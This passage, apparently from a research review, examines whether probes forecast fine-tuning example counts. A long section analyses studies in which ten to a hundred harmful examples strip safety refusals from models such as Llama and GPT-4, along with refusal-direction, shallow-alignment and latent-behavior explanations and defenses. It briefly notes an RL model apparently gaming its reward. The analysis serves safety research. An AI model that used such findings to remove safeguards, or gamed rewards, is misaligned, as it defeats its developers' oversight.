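These totals cover all the tasks, and results varied a lot between tasks. On the irregular-verb task, RoBERTa-base needed 10 contradicting examples, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. All the models could learn to recognize irregular verbs when no other feature fitted the labels, so their final accuracy on that feature would not have predicted the tenfold difference.

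The single-feature tests involved training the whole model, so they don't show whether a linear probe would have read the features equally well. The models also differed in both size and pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure codelengths, but Lovering's hypothesis could explain their result if long pretraining makes grammatical features easier to extract relative to surface ones.

### The same bias under reinforcement learning

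Both studies trained classifiers on labeled sentences. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the pattern holds when a model generates text and learns from rewards, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of film reviews. They gave a higher reward for positive continuations if the opening had the target feature, and for negative ones if it didn't.

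When the training data contained no counterexamples, rewards on test prompts that separated the two features rose with relative extractability. When the target was the easier feature to extract, GPT-2 earned high rewards on counterexamples without having trained on any. The other three tasks needed more evidence as the target became relatively harder:

| Target feature | Competing feature | Relative extractability | Share of counterexamples needed |
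|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opens with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces | Opens with a hyphen | 0.19 | 50% |

With 24,576 training prompts, these shares amount to about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 counterexamples.

The result in the last row is doubtful. Counterexamples always call for negative text, so a model can earn full reward on them by always writing negative text. In that task, the reward for prompts with both features fell sharply at high rates of counterexamples, and Cruz and colleagues think the model may have learned to do this. In most tasks, GPT-2 also failed to respond correctly to prompts with the target feature alone, so it had not fully learned the intended rule.

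The evidence is also thin because the study had six tasks in this setup and four in a similar one about toxic text, and the researchers discarded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature. They computed codelengths with Lovering's method. The study extends the earlier result from labels to generated text, but it is no closer to being a test of frozen representations.

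### Relabeled facts

Mehri and Schütze take a relation that a model already knows, such as which continent a place is in, and replace each answer with a random animal, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tune the model on some of the new pairs, such as Paris and "crab", without mentioning continents or the replacement rule. If the model answers "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data, it has used its knowledge that Paris and Munich are on the same continent.

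The prompts present these facts as part of a novel in which each place has an animal emblem. Every relation has at least 25 places or other subjects for fine-tuning, with at least four for each answer. The researchers trained all the model's weights for 20 passes through the training data, using four wordings of each fact, and kept a fifth wording for the test. Every model learned its training facts perfectly, so any errors on new subjects were failures to generalize.

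To measure readability, they gave the original model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and took its representation at the end of the word "Paris". They reduced this to 16 numbers, its positions along the directions in which the subjects' representations varied most, and trained a linear probe to predict the continent from them. Using only the subjects set aside for fine-tuning, they trained the probe on nine-tenths and tested it on the rest, repeating this with new probes until every subject had been tested. They chose the layer using a further split within each training portion. The readability score was the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

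The test covered 70 relations in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within every model, the more readable relations generalized better, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92.

Mehri and Schütze tested whether readable relations were simply the ones a model knows best, or the ones with the most training subjects. They controlled for how accurately the model recalled the original facts, the number of possible answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects, and how often the subjects appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. With all four held constant, the correlations were still between 0.70 and 0.82. In the smallest model, replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts or events, left the correlation at 0.91 to 0.93.

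Recall was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. Controlling for readability lowered these to between 0.40 and 0.58, so recall still had some predictive value of its own. A model can therefore recall two sets of facts equally well but be able to build on only one of them. This complicates the distinction between elicitation and teaching, because both sets would count as present in a test of recall. It may also explain why OLMo-7B, in Merullo and colleagues' study, could name star constellations from a few examples even though they had no good linear map, since those prompts required only recall.

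The probe predicts something about individual mistakes as well as about whole relations, though most errors had some other cause. Mehri and Schütze took 37,571 wrong answers from fine-tuned models and undid the replacement in each, so that "zebra" for Munich became "Asia". They then compared the results with several possible explanations, dividing the credit when more than one fitted. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its subjects. The original model's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

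### Why the correlation is so high, and what it leaves out

This is the strongest evidence so far for the readability view, but the experiment is unusually favorable to it. Random relabeling changes the groups' names but not their members, so the probe and the fine-tuned model have to solve the same sorting problem. A probe that separates European places from Asian ones also separates the places relabeled "crab" from those relabeled "zebra". If the groups are already linearly separable, fine-tuning only has to attach a new word to each.

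The probe also learns from almost the same number of subjects as the fine-tuned model, so its score roughly measures how well the probe does with the amount of data used for fine-tuning. That makes the score more useful for prediction than the accuracy the probe would reach with unlimited data, which few-shot theory suggests can be a poor guide to how fast a model learns. But it doesn't show that a probe trained on thousands of labels would predict equally well.

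Mehri and Schütze measured accuracy after training on a given set of examples, not how many examples were needed to reach a target accuracy. Suppose a model trained on 30 subjects gets 60% of new subjects right for one relation and 50% for another. With 300 subjects, the first might level off at 65% while the second reaches 90%. If the target is 80%, the second relation needs at most 300 subjects, while the first may never reach it with any amount of data. To find example counts, the researchers would have to train the model on each relation with several amounts of data and see where accuracy reached the target.

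The results are also about facts, not behaviors such as refusal. The score depends on the first token of a one-word label from a short list, whereas a refusal is a whole answer. Before fine-tuning, the model doesn't link Paris with a crab or any other animal, but it may have a strong tendency to refuse, which a probe for harmful requests doesn't measure.

The researchers also did not change how readable a relation was. Relations with a clear linear structure may have other properties that help a model generalize and that the four controls did not account for.

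### Comparing models instead of concepts

The experiment with relabeled facts compares relations inside one model. A developer choosing among several models would want to know which will respond best to the same fine-tuning, and the experiment does not test that.

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tested whether probe accuracies predict fine-tuned scores for 25 language models on six standard classification tasks, such as recognizing paraphrases. They probed each model's 12 layers for seven properties of sentences, including tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, which gave 84 accuracies per model. For each task, they chose the three accuracies that best predicted the fine-tuned scores. Predictions from these three had 42% to 81% less error than predictions from random numbers.

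Some of this improvement probably comes from the selection, though selection can't explain all of it. There are 95,284 ways to choose three accuracies out of 84, while the baseline used random numbers without picking the best set. The baseline's error varied by 5 to 6% between random draws. If the draws followed a normal distribution, the lowest error among 95,284 independent draws would be more than 20% below average.

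The choice of models raises another doubt. The 25 models came from only five originals, and 20 of them were copies that Zhu and colleagues had damaged by training on scrambled text. Damage can lower both probe accuracy and fine-tuned scores without either affecting the other. The best predictors also often had little to do with the task. For example, probe accuracies for tense alone cut the error in predicting fine-tuned scores by 76% on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. These accuracies seem to reflect a model's general condition more than how readable a particular concept is.

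One of the study's comparisons does support the readability view. Most of the seven probe types tested were nonlinear, but a plain linear probe reduced the error by 66% on average, compared with 67% for whichever type was most accurate. The study did not measure how many examples fine-tuning needed.

*TuneAhead* (2026), a later paper on forecasting, also uses short trial runs. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss over the first steps of training and uses the slope as one predictor of the final score. This requires some fine-tuning, so the method is in line with the view that only training reveals what a model can learn.

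A newer study by Yang and Park (2026), *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, avoided the problem of damaged copies by training 278 small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. The models learned from statements about 5,175 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never saw the cities' coordinates. The researchers then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from both groups.

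The models had almost the same pretraining loss, but their best accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 reached 30%. When Yang and Park ranked the models by a linear probe run before fine-tuning, the top tenth contained seven of those 15. A random tenth would contain one or two, and the tenth with the lowest pretraining loss contained two. The probe clearly helped identify the best models, but about three-quarters of its top tenth fell short of 30%, and eight models that reached 30% ranked lower.

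On questions about cities in the same group, the median accuracy was 89%, and models that failed the mixed test did as well as models that passed it. If this easier test defined success, there would be little difference between the models for readability to explain. Whether a probe seems useful can therefore depend on which test defines the example count.

Accuracy on one probe also leaves out most of the geometry. An earlier study of the same artificial world, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), pretrained a model on seven geometric tasks and then introduced 100 invented cities through only one of them. The model could use the new cities in the other tasks when that one task was calculating angles, but not when it was calculating distances, although both runs had 100,000 examples.

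The similarity of representations between separate models, each trained on one task, partly predicted generalization. A linear probe could read the cities' coordinates in most of those models, but their representations differed greatly in directions that the probe ignored. Park measured similarity by comparing the whole arrangement of the cities, and the result suggests that broader measures of geometry may predict generalization where a single probe's accuracy does not.

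### The missing experiment

No study described here combines a linear probe on a frozen model with measured example counts for many behaviors. Lovering and colleagues measured something close to example counts, but with a different predictor. Mehri and Schütze used a suitable probe to predict a different outcome. Kane and colleagues compared behaviors, but not by the number of examples they needed. Theory doesn't fill the gap either, since according to *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), researchers still don't understand well how, and under what conditions, a pretrained starting point reduces the data that fine-tuning needs.

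The experiment could use one model and 50 behaviors, including refusals, writing styles, character traits and hidden abilities. Before any fine-tuning, researchers would train linear probes for the concept behind each behavior, using several different numbers of labels. They would then fine-tune the model on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096 distinct examples, and record the smallest number at which each behavior passed its threshold. With three random repeats at each of the 13 sizes, this would take 1,950 runs, fewer than the 3,471 that Warstadt and colleagues did, though their models were much smaller.

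Testing 50 behaviors instead of 20 would estimate the correlation more precisely. If the sample correlation were 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.82 with 20 behaviors and from about 0.39 to 0.75 with 50.

Besides readability, the researchers would need to record the other main factors that could explain how few examples fine-tuning needs. These are how often the model already shows the behavior, because a model close to the threshold needs little training whatever its geometry, and how much information each example carries. The researchers would also need to tune the number of passes and the learning rate separately for each dataset size.

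The three views predict different results. If readability determines how many examples are needed, the frozen probes should predict that number even after controlling for a codelength computed with all the weights free to change. If only training reveals what is latent, that codelength should predict the number well and the probes should add little. If the shape of the loss determines the number, the best predictor should be the loss's slope and curvature along the path the weights take when trained on the examples.

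The hardest part may be choosing what to probe. With relabeled facts, the concept is clear because the original answers define the groups. Refusals could depend on whether a request is harmful, whether it resembles requests in the safety training data, or whether the model is about to refuse, and probes for these could differ in accuracy. High accuracy would not show which one the model uses. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) concludes that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the model represents a concept linearly.

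The demonstrations would need similar care, because examples of harmful compliance also fit the simpler rule "comply with everything". Lovering's results suggest that the number of examples needed depends on how easily the model can learn each rule that fits. The experiment should therefore include at least two sets of demonstrations for each behavior, one that fits the simpler rule and one that rules it out.

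## Why a few harmful examples undo safety training

Researchers have probably published more counts of the fine-tuning examples needed to remove refusal than to change any other behavior. The counts are low for every model in the studies below, and researchers offer three main explanations. Refusals may depend on one direction or a few in the model's representations, safety training may change little beyond the first words of an answer, or safety training may never have removed the model's ability and readiness to comply.

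### Counts from 2023 to 2026

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on ten harmful examples raised the share of Llama's answers that received the worst harmfulness rating from 0.3% to 50.0%. With fifty examples, the share rose to 80.3%, and with a hundred, it was about the same, at 80.0%.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported higher figures the same month. They fine-tuned eight open models from five organizations on 100 examples each. The models complied with 0% to 25.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 98% to 99.5% after. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, compliance was 93.0% after 50 examples, 99.5% after 100, and 100% after 500 or 2,000. That model's safety training had used about 100,000 examples.

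A month later, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning GPT-4 on 340 examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 6.8% to 94.9%. When the researchers trained on random subsets, about 30 examples had nearly the same effect, although more of the answers were only partly harmful. Because 340 was only the size of the dataset, the increase from 10 and 100 to 340 doesn't show that stronger models need more examples. The fine-tuned GPT-4 directly answered only 10 of 16 harder requests, so more examples would be needed to pass a stricter test.

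Newer models have not done noticeably better. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on ten harmful examples with LoRA. The models then complied with 69% to 74% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, on 100 examples, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 96.4%. By 2026 researchers had also reported weakening models' refusals by training on a single prompt.

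Small differences between these figures mean little. Four studies fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. One of them, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), is by a team that overlaps with the 2023 group.

| Study | Harmful answers after 100 examples |
|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | 80.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | 88.9% |
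| Zhang and colleagues | 95.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | 98.5% |

With a threshold of 90%, a hundred examples are enough in two of the studies and too few in the other two. The studies differed in both training and grading. For their 2023 figure, Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst score on a five-point scale, while Yang and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that software searching for typical refusal phrases misses some refusals by fine-tuned models, and more in some models than in others. These missed refusals would make a model look more damaged than it is.

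### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What harmful examples do | What should raise the number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal depends on one direction, or a small cone of directions | Move representations away from those directions, or turn the directions themselves | Keeping representations in place along those directions, or spreading refusal over more of them |
| Safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer | Change those tokens back | Safety training that reaches further into the answer, or protection for the first tokens |
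| Safety training never removed the compliant behavior | Bring it out again | Removing the knowledge and habits behind the behavior |

All three explanations could be true of the same model, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others. For example, a refusal direction might control the first few tokens of a response, and those tokens might be all that holds back a behavior the model still has. The last column is the best place to look for differences between the explanations.

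### Directions and cones

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues proposed the simplest version in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). A refusal direction is a direction in representation space that makes a model refuse when present and comply when removed. Finding one is stronger evidence than an accurate probe because it involves changing the representation and observing the effect on behavior.

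Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that there is a whole cone of such directions. If b₁ to b_k are the cone's basic directions, the cone contains every combination

α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + α_k b_k, with no α below zero

With two basic directions, this is a flat wedge, and every direction inside it affects refusal. They also warn that two directions at right angles don't always work independently, since removing one can change what the other does.

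The number of directions that matter may depend on the model's size. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing one direction was enough to suppress refusals in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Removing three directions increased compliance further, and removing five increased it again.

If the number of directions determined how many examples fine-tuning needs, larger models should need more. Asif and Amiri's results are at most weak evidence of this. After ten examples, Qwen2.5 complied with 74.0% of AdvBench requests at 7 billion parameters and 71.0% at 14 billion, while Gemma-2 complied with 72.3% at 2 billion and 69.0% at 9 billion. These differences of about three percentage points are smaller than the gap between two studies of the same model, and the directions were counted in different Qwen models.

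### How the cone moved under ten examples

Asif and Amiri measured what happens to the cone while fine-tuning is under way. They extracted a cone with four basic directions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained the model on ten harmful examples, and compared later checkpoints with the original. If B₀ is the matrix whose columns are the four original directions, B_t is the same matrix extracted again at checkpoint t, and h is the representation of a harmful request, then

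alignment = ‖B₀ᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

drift = 1 − ¼‖B₀ᵀB_t‖\*

Alignment is 1 when the representation lies entirely within the cone's four dimensions and 0 when none of it does. The starred norm sums the cosines of the angles between the old and new sets of directions, so drift is 0 if the four dimensions have not moved and 1 if they are all at right angles to the old ones. Training also pushes on the representation, and a third measure, interference, is the length of the part of that push that lies in the original four dimensions, divided by the length of the whole push.

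| Checkpoint | Alignment | Drift | Interference | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

(The final 41% is well below the 70.5% that the same model reached with LoRA. The table probably describes a different method, which leaves the weights alone and trains small edits to the representations.)

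A drift of 0.31 would result if each direction turned by about 46 degrees. At first, the four directions shared the activity inside the cone almost equally, with 31% on the largest, but by the end the largest had 53%. The first measured interference value was already four times the chance level, since a push in a random direction through a 4,096-dimensional space would score about √(4/4096), or 0.03.

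The alignment figures look odd, though, because an alignment of 0.91 means that about 83% of the representation's squared length lies in four dimensions out of 4,096. This leaves little room for everything else the model has to represent about the request, so the four dimensions may also contain something common to all prompts. The same measurements on harmless requests would show whether they do, but Asif and Amiri do not report them.

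### Why drift is not a forecast

Drift closely tracks the loss of refusals, but like Springer and colleagues' Overlap Score, it requires a fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, drift is zero for every model, so it can't predict how many examples it would take to remove a model's refusals.

The close match is also weaker evidence than it appears, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. For example, the checkpoint number in the table's first column correlates with compliance about as well as drift does.

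Alignment and interference are informative at the start of fine-tuning. To use them to predict how many examples fine-tuning needs, researchers would have to compare them with measured example counts across many models or behaviors. The five models in this study would be a poor test, because ten examples damaged them all to a similar extent. Differences might appear after one, two or five examples.

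There is better evidence that movement within the cone helps cause the damage. The paper's defense, also called RefusalGuard, adds a penalty to the loss when an edit moves a representation within the cone's dimensions. Harmful compliance reached 41% without the penalty, 12% with a moderate penalty, and 7%, the starting level, with a strong one. The score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.781 without the penalty to 0.772 with the moderate one and 0.749 with the strong one. Edits could still move representations in the other 4,092 dimensions without penalty, but that movement did much less harm.

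Penalizing the cone's four dimensions may restrain learning in general if they contain most of the representation's length. A control that instead penalized four dimensions with equally large activations that are unrelated to refusal would show whether the effect is specific to the cone.

### Safety in the first few tokens

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 50% to 0.1% and changes nothing else. The whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, but if the model does produce the first token, it is as likely as before to produce the rest.

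Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training has roughly this effect, and suggested two reasons. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so there is little chance to penalize it for continuing one.

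They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained models, token by token, on harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(token) · log[p(token) / q(token)]

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. It is zero when the models agree. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

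The first few words of an answer could alone account for much of a model's safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of harmful requests. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. When the safety-trained model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

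On this account, the model has very little to learn from fine-tuning. If it initially complies with harmful requests 1.5% of the time, making compliance its usual choice takes about −log₂ 0.015, or 6 bits, of information, far less than one written answer contains. The training curves from Qi and colleagues fit this account. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

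The explanation predicts that protecting the first tokens should protect refusals. To test this, the researchers changed the fine-tuning loss so that each token's gradient is multiplied by

w = 2 / (1 + ρ^β)

Here ρ is the factor by which fine-tuning has already raised that token's probability, and β sets the strength of the protection. Once a token has become ten times as likely, a β of 2 leaves 2% of its gradient, while a β of 0.1 leaves 89%. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the protection and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The protected models still learned harmless tasks almost as well as usual. The largest loss was in Llama's mathematics score, which was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

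So the first tokens strongly affect how quickly fine-tuning works. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose the protection. But it is part of the training procedure, not the model, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can train without it.

The explanation's other prediction has weaker support. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, many paired with answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. This extended the model's safety beyond the start of its answers. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. But it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although the damage was smaller in several cases. If shallow safety training were the main reason so few examples are needed, this model's safety should have been much harder to undo.

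A fairer test would start from a model with deeper safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that suppresses harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 as standard training does. Fine-tuning models trained each way on 1, 2, 4 and more harmful examples would show whether deeper safety takes more examples to undo.

A model whose refusals are shallow can still register harm after the first few words of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. From the representation at that marker, a linear classifier could easily separate harmful from harmless text, and the separation improved further into the answer. The separation was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) likewise distinguishes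 recognizing harm from acting on that recognition. Harm can be readable in places that refusals do not depend on, as with Wei and colleagues' attention heads.

### Whether compliance was there all along

Yang and colleagues describe their result as exposing "latent harmfulness". Besides the low example counts, there is some evidence that compliance with harmful requests was latent. The pretrained Llama-2-7B complied with most harmful requests before it was trained to refuse, so the behavior existed at an earlier stage, much as the hidden abilities did in Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models.

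The way harmful compliance spreads beyond the training examples also suggests that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already had. Yang and colleagues tested their models on three kinds of harmful request that were missing from the training examples. They trained only in English, but Llama-2-13B-Chat's harmful compliance also rose from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. The model must have learned French, and most of what it wrote about, before it was fine-tuned on a hundred short English answers. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 55.8 to 55.1.

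This makes a convincing case that the model already had the knowledge, but it is less clear that the model already tended to use it. In the 2024 study, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests after fine-tuning, compared with 68.6% for the pretrained model. Fine-tuning therefore did more than restore the earlier behavior, though the gap could also exist because pretrained models are unreliable at following any instruction.

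Even so, latency only roughly predicts how many examples fine-tuning needs. For instance, it cannot explain why, in Guo and colleagues' experiment, 100 harmless examples ruined a model's refusals under full fine-tuning but not under LoRA.

### Repair with one example

If safety training is easy to undo, the damage may be easy to undo as well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 1,000 harmful examples and then trained them briefly on one example of a refusal. The table shows harmful compliance for the models that saw 500 harmful examples:

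| Model | Original | After 500 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 99.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 99.1% | 10.3% |

All three ended below their original level. The results after 100 and 1,000 harmful examples were almost identical. GPT-4.1 went from 96.4% back to 0% with ten safety examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service would accept.

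An algorithm picked the one example from 256 candidates by checking which would bring the model closest to its original answers on harmful requests without changing its answers on other tasks. The whole procedure therefore used far more data than a single example. But selection accounts for only part of the effect, since training on a single refusal about a particular topic also lowered Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 95.2% to between 0.6% and 16.4%.

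The order of training matters more. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, and it still gave the worst possible answer 23.0% of the time. The harmful examples in a mixture counteract the safe ones throughout training, which doesn't happen when the safe examples are added afterward.

The repaired models did not refuse everything, although doing so would also have passed the harmfulness test and been consistent with a single example of refusal. They scored as well as before on mathematics, database queries and dialogue summaries, so they must still have been able to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, would be a harder test of whether the old boundary had come back in the same place.

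If the cone explanation is right, the repair can be this fast only if harmful fine-tuning leaves most of the cone intact or one refusal is enough to turn it back. Asif and Amiri reported a final drift of 0.31, which is compatible with the first possibility, but neither team measured the cone after a repair.

The first-token explanation accounts for most of the result. One refusal teaches the model how to begin, and even pretrained models tend to finish a refusal safely once it has begun. But the explanation fits poorly with one experiment, in which some of the damaged models opened with a refusal and then complied anyway. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers of this kind to 96.4% of requests, and one safety example reduced this to 0%. The opening words were already safe, so the repair must have changed something later in the answer.

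If fine-tuning elicits behaviors the model already has, it should work quickly in both directions, because a thousand harmful examples need not erase the model's ability to refuse, just as safety training did not erase its ability to comply. This also fits the finding that more heavily damaged models were no harder to repair. However, one example was enough to repair them, and training can't use fewer, so the test could not detect smaller differences in how easily they recovered. Greenblatt and colleagues' small transformers needed more data to recover, and they did show such differences.

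Zhang and colleagues propose that nearly all refusals push the weights the same way. They split the gradient from a safety example into separate directions and found that the 20 largest accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. The directions from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those from the full set of safety examples. If refusals do share these directions, further examples are mostly redundant. This also fits the view that refusals depend on a few steep directions in weight space.

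Some of this would be true of any short text. Each token adds at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a brief answer about cooking has a concentrated gradient too. The overlap also rises automatically if the directions from the full set fill most of the available space. Comparing these results with gradients from ordinary answers would show how much of the pattern is specific to refusals. The researchers' convergence proof does not establish how few examples are needed, because it limits the number of gradient steps for a given training set.

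### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows that ten examples is a small number for a behavior of this kind. "Comply with every request" is a very simple rule, and a model may be able to learn any equally simple rule from ten examples. If so, the low count would come from the rule's simplicity and have little to do with refusal directions, shallow safety training or latent behavior.

To test whether a few harmful examples are enough because the model already has the harmful behavior, researchers would have to count the examples needed to teach equally simple behaviors that it does not have. They could train a model to end every answer with the same string of invented syllables, using the same training procedure and demonstrations as long as the harmful ones. If that also took ten examples, the refusal results would need no special explanation, but if it took several hundred, the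 case that the harmful behavior was already there would be much stronger. Kane and colleagues made the right kind of comparison, between distress and answering in Greek, but they did not count examples.

Invented syllables are an imperfect control because models are already good at copying. A cleaner test would compare the same behavior in two models that differ only in whether it is latent. Developers could pretrain one model on ordinary data and the other on the same data with a particular hazardous subject removed, which Yang and colleagues recommend as a safeguard. They would then give both models the same safety training and harmful fine-tuning.

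The test would have to score whether the model tries to answer separately from whether it answers correctly. If the filtered model started answering after ten examples but got everything wrong, that would suggest ten examples are enough to change whether a model tries, while the number needed for a correct answer depends on what it learned in pretraining. Most of the studies above grade whether a response is harmful or a refusal, which does not fully separate the two.

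## Whether measurements taken before fine-tuning forecast changes in behavior

Someone about to fine-tune a model might want to forecast which behaviors will change, how far they will change, or how many examples it will take for one of them to pass a threshold. A method can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Suppose 1,000 examples raise a model's rate of flattery from 5% to 40% and its rate of deception from 5% to 20%. Deception reaches 20% within the first 50 examples and then levels off, while flattery hardly changes until example 800. Flattery changes more overall, but deception needs far fewer examples to pass 15%. A method that correctly ranks the two behaviors by final change would therefore give the wrong order if it were used to rank them by how few examples they need.

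### Persona vectors

Much of the recent work on forecasting uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in representation space that tracks a character trait, such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers instruct a model to show the trait, then instruct it to show the opposite, and collect its answers under both instructions. A second model grades the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or fail to follow the instruction. They average the representations over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract:

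v = average representation with the trait − average representation without it

Steering the model by adding v to its representations should then strengthen the trait.

The same vector can measure a dataset before anyone trains on it. For each prompt, researchers compare the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given anyway, and see how much further the dataset's answer lies along v:

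projection difference = average of (h_data − h_own) · v/‖v‖

Subtracting the model's own answer matters because some prompts, such as questions about crimes, may lie far along an "evil" direction whatever the answer is.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on data meant to bring out evil, sycophancy or invented facts, and on data with narrower flaws. The farther a model's representations moved along a persona vector during fine-tuning, the higher its later trait score tended to be, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Like the Overlap Score, that distance can be measured only after training. The projection difference can be measured beforehand, and it also rose with the later trait score. It could help predict which trait will shift, and perhaps how far, but not how many examples the shift requires, because it is an average and comes out about the same for ten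 examples as for ten thousand of the same kind.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of these directions by extracting vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the method works only once the model can write coherently. The vector for evil reached its full steering strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor barely worked by the end of pretraining.

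Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the corresponding vectors from the end of pretraining. So quite different directions can push a model toward the same trait, and the exact direction a researcher finds may matter less than one would expect.

If the readability view is right, a trait whose direction forms early and lasts should take few examples to bring out, and humor should take more than evil. Nobody seems to have tested this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that how often a model showed a trait when prompted did not track how strongly the trait's vector steered the model, so it isn't clear which of the two a forecast should use. Failing to find a vector also proves little, because in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a direction that the standard method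 could not extract from a model could be recovered from a related fine-tuned version.

### Which behavior will change

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested persona vectors and several rivals on a large scale. They trained four base models to follow one value at a time, choosing from 49 values based on Anthropic's published constitution for its models, and measured the effect on 66 values. The measurements came from dilemmas in which two values recommend different actions. If a model sided with a value in a share a of its dilemmas before training and a′ afterward, the effect was

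G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) for a rise, and (a′ − a)/a for a fall

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. A fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

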